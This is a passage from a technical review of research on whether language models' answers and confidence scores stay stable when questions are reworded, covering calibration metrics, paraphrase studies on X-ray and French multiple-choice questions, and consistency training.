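Hua and colleagues describe this as minimal variation, which may be true for any single template. But if each of 12 templates independently had a 3% chance of changing the result, the result would change at least once for about 31% of questions.

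The scoring objection applies more to some studies than others. Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable next token as the answer, so a model that began its reply in an unexpected way could lose credit. Faghih and colleagues graded free-form answers and treated equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same, so rigid grading is a less plausible explanation for the conflict rates they found.

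### When the wording changes but the answer doesn't

A separate question is whether the confidence score stays the same when the wording changes and the answer does not. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, define three properties of a confidence score:

- **Robustness** means that the score barely changes when the prompt changes but the answer keeps its meaning.
- **Stability** means that, for a fixed prompt, answers with the same meaning get similar scores.
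- **Sensitivity** means that answers with different meanings get different scores.

Robustness here is one minus the average standard deviation of the scores. If three prompts produce the same answer with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.08 and the robustness is 0.92. Stability uses the same calculation for repeated samples from one prompt. Sensitivity compares the largest and smallest groups of sampled answers with the same meaning. It is the average score gap between the two groups minus the average gap within the largest group. If eight answers naming Canberra all score 0.8 and two naming Sydney both score 0.5, those gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the sensitivity is 0.3.

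They tested ten estimators on 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. Besides token probabilities and stated confidence, the estimators included:

- **P(True)**, which shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True".
- **P(IK)**, short for "I know", a small classifier that reads the model's internal values at the end of the question, before it has written an answer.
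- **SAPLMA**, a similar classifier that reads the internal values at the end of the answer.
- **Platt scaling**, applied here to the sequence likelihood (a score computed from the answer's token probabilities).

These are averages over the models for PopQA, one of the four sets:

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC for errors | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
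| Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score responds to the answer. P(IK) is well calibrated and ranks errors well, but its sensitivity is zero because it is computed from the question alone. If rewording changed the answer from Canberra to Sydney, P(IK) could fall only in response to the new wording.

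Xia and colleagues use a simulation to show how this can happen. They give each question a random difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer falls as the difficulty rises. A score that depends only on difficulty then has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to a given question.

High robustness isn't necessarily good, since a confidence score that is always 0.5 is perfectly robust. Platt scaling raised robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 but lowered sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04, while AUROC stayed at 0.84. This is probably because it compressed the scores into a narrower range, which shrank all the differences between them, including the useful ones.

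These robustness figures also can't show whether confidence predicts changed answers, because they leave out every prompt that changed the answer's meaning. The prompts varied only in their instructions, not in the question. Xia and colleagues also excluded confidence based on repeated sampling, because their measures already require several samples.

### Confidence in judging a solution

Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), in *ConfProBench*, studied the stability of stated confidence in a different task. They gave worked solutions to 1,200 science problems to 14 models that accept both text and images, and asked each model to state the probability that each step was correct. They then replaced words with synonyms, changed sentence structure, or altered the accompanying image by scaling, rotation, noise or color inversion.

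Confidence changed by more than 0.01 on 16% to 62% of the steps, depending on the model, and by more than 0.2 on at most 9%. Changes in sentence structure affected confidence more than synonyms or altered images did.

Some models had stable confidence because they barely distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its confidence on only 16% of steps, but its stated probability averaged about 3 points higher for correct steps than for incorrect ones. For Gemini-2.5-flash, the difference was 48 points, but its confidence changed on 39% of steps.

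The benchmark's confidence measure can also stay the same when a model reverses its verdict. If a model states a probability of at least 0.5 that a step is correct, that number is its confidence. Otherwise, its confidence is one minus that number. Suppose rewording a step lowers the stated probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The verdict changes from "correct" to "incorrect", but the confidence is 0.9 both times.

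### Do uncertain answers change more often?

*ProSA* (2024) introduced a measure of prompt sensitivity for individual questions, where earlier work had mostly compared average scores on whole datasets. It also used the model's confidence while generating an answer to investigate why some questions were more sensitive than others.

The clearest direct test uses yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model that takes an image and a question. They computed the entropy of its "yes" and "no" probabilities for each original question, then checked whether any of about five paraphrases changed the answer. With only two possible answers, entropy ranks predictions by confidence in the same order as the margin does.

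The main test used 861 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays that the model had not been fine-tuned on. Rewording changed the answer to 114 of them, or 13%. Entropy predicted which answers would change with an AUROC of 0.82. The result was almost the same on a second collection of X-rays, with a second model, and after excluding paraphrases that might have changed the meaning.

The entropy score also helped with selective classification. When the system declined the 20% of questions with the highest entropy, the error rate on the remaining questions fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the share of answers that changed under rewording fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. The declined questions therefore accounted for about 62% of the answers that changed. This is close to the result for photographs recaptured from a screen, where the 20% of images with the lowest MSP contained 58% of the failures.

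However, the X-ray study included questions the model originally got wrong, whereas the recapture study excluded misclassified originals. Some of the X-ray study's AUROC may therefore come from entropy detecting ordinary errors. MedGemma was wrong on about 74 of the 861 questions, so at least 40 of the 114 changeable answers were originally correct. The study doesn't report how well entropy identified those answers.

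Sadanandan and Behzadan had also fine-tuned the model to answer consistently. Before this fine-tuning, its accuracy on PadChest was 78.7%, but rewording changed its answers to 74% of the questions. Even if the model had used a perfect confidence score to decline a fifth of the questions, at least 67% of its remaining answers would still have changed. Training for consistency may also have strengthened the link between entropy and robustness, as adversarial training seems to do for images.

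A useless model can also have a high AUROC. Before fine-tuning, the second model, LLaVA-RAD, answered "yes" to 90% of the PadChest questions. Entropy predicted which answers would change under rewording with an AUROC of 0.95, because the few that changed were its least confident ones. After fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.83.

Varying the weights with dropout added little in this setting. Ten passes gave almost identical outputs, probably because dropout affected only a small added part of the network and switched off only 5% of that part's units. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error on PadChest from 11.1% to 3.6% but left the ranking unchanged, as it always does with two-class outputs.

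### Typing errors in French

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) extend the test to general-purpose models and to questions with up to five options. They took 4,200 French questions covering seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and product reviews, and removed apostrophes, removed accents or added typing errors. Each question had a lightly and a more heavily altered version. The heavier version changed about 5% of the words when apostrophes were removed, and 10% when accents were removed or typing errors added.

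The changes had a small effect on average. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the heavier version lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Correct answers that became wrong were concentrated among questions with a small original margin between the two leading options, which was also a sign of fragility in the X-ray study.

This fits the margin argument for image classifiers, but it doesn't show that an answer with a large margin will stay the same under every rewording. A paraphrase may change a sentence's structure and nearly all of its words, so it may move the logits much further than a missing accent does.

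Temperature scaling fitted on the original questions still improved the probabilities on the altered ones, unlike in the experiments with heavily clouded satellite images. This may also be because the changes to the questions were mild. Correcting the spelling and then applying the temperature gave better probabilities than either step alone.

Confidence can also be high when a factual answer is wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports this for two sets of trivia questions, though confidence was close to zero when the model declined to answer. The incorrect answers may be stable but wrong, as with the misclassified retinal scans.

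A limited search found no study that reports how often answers change at each confidence level for open-ended questions, where the model writes its own answer. The X-ray and French studies both used fixed options, which make the margin easy to compute. In open-ended answers, the model may spread probability over many phrasings of the same fact, so a low token probability doesn't necessarily mean the answer is close to changing.

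### Building rewording into the score

One way to estimate confidence is to reword the question and measure how often the answer stays the same, as test-time augmentation does for images. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) includes this among several ways of varying a model's output. It rewords the context in the prompt by translating it into another language and back, then passes features of the resulting answers to a separate model that estimates confidence. It also generates several answers from the unchanged prompt, one with each of two standard search methods and three by random sampling. None of this requires access to the language model's probabilities.

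Each paraphrase requires another answer from the model, so testing five takes six answers instead of one. The paraphrases must also be written and checked for meaning. Rotating a photograph takes almost no computation, but rewording a question usually takes another model, which may change the question's meaning.

A few paraphrases are also only weak evidence of robustness. If a model keeps its original answer on five independent paraphrases, the bound for sampled neighbors guarantees a neighbor consistency of only 0.55 at the 95% level. With 30 paraphrases, it guarantees 0.90. Even these bounds may be too optimistic for real use, because paraphrases written by one model in response to one prompt are probably more alike than questions from different people.

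In the study by Faghih and colleagues, taking the majority answer over paraphrases didn't reliably improve accuracy. Across the 13 models and four benchmarks, the change ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 3.8. Agreement among the answers to the paraphrases could still be useful as a confidence score, since it can help identify fragile answers without correcting them.

They also asked models to paraphrase each question and then answer it with all the versions in context. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, which they attribute partly to the models recovering knowledge they already had. But some models also guessed much more often. GPT-3.5 declined far fewer questions, so its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which is a worse result for a system meant to avoid errors.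 GPT-4.1 did better, with correct answers rising from 39.4% to 41.8% and wrong answers from 50.0% to 50.2%.

Training can make it unnecessary to run several rewordings of each prompt in everyday use. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) run a model on 4 to 15 versions of each prompt and take the answer that wins more than half of the votes. They then train the model to give that answer for every version, and to bring its less confident outputs closer to the more confident ones that agree with the majority. Over 11 datasets, agreement between versions rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and average F1 rose by 8.9 points.

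The method doesn't use correct labels, so it strengthens the majority answer even when that answer is wrong. On such questions, training would make the model more consistent and probably more confident without making it more accurate.
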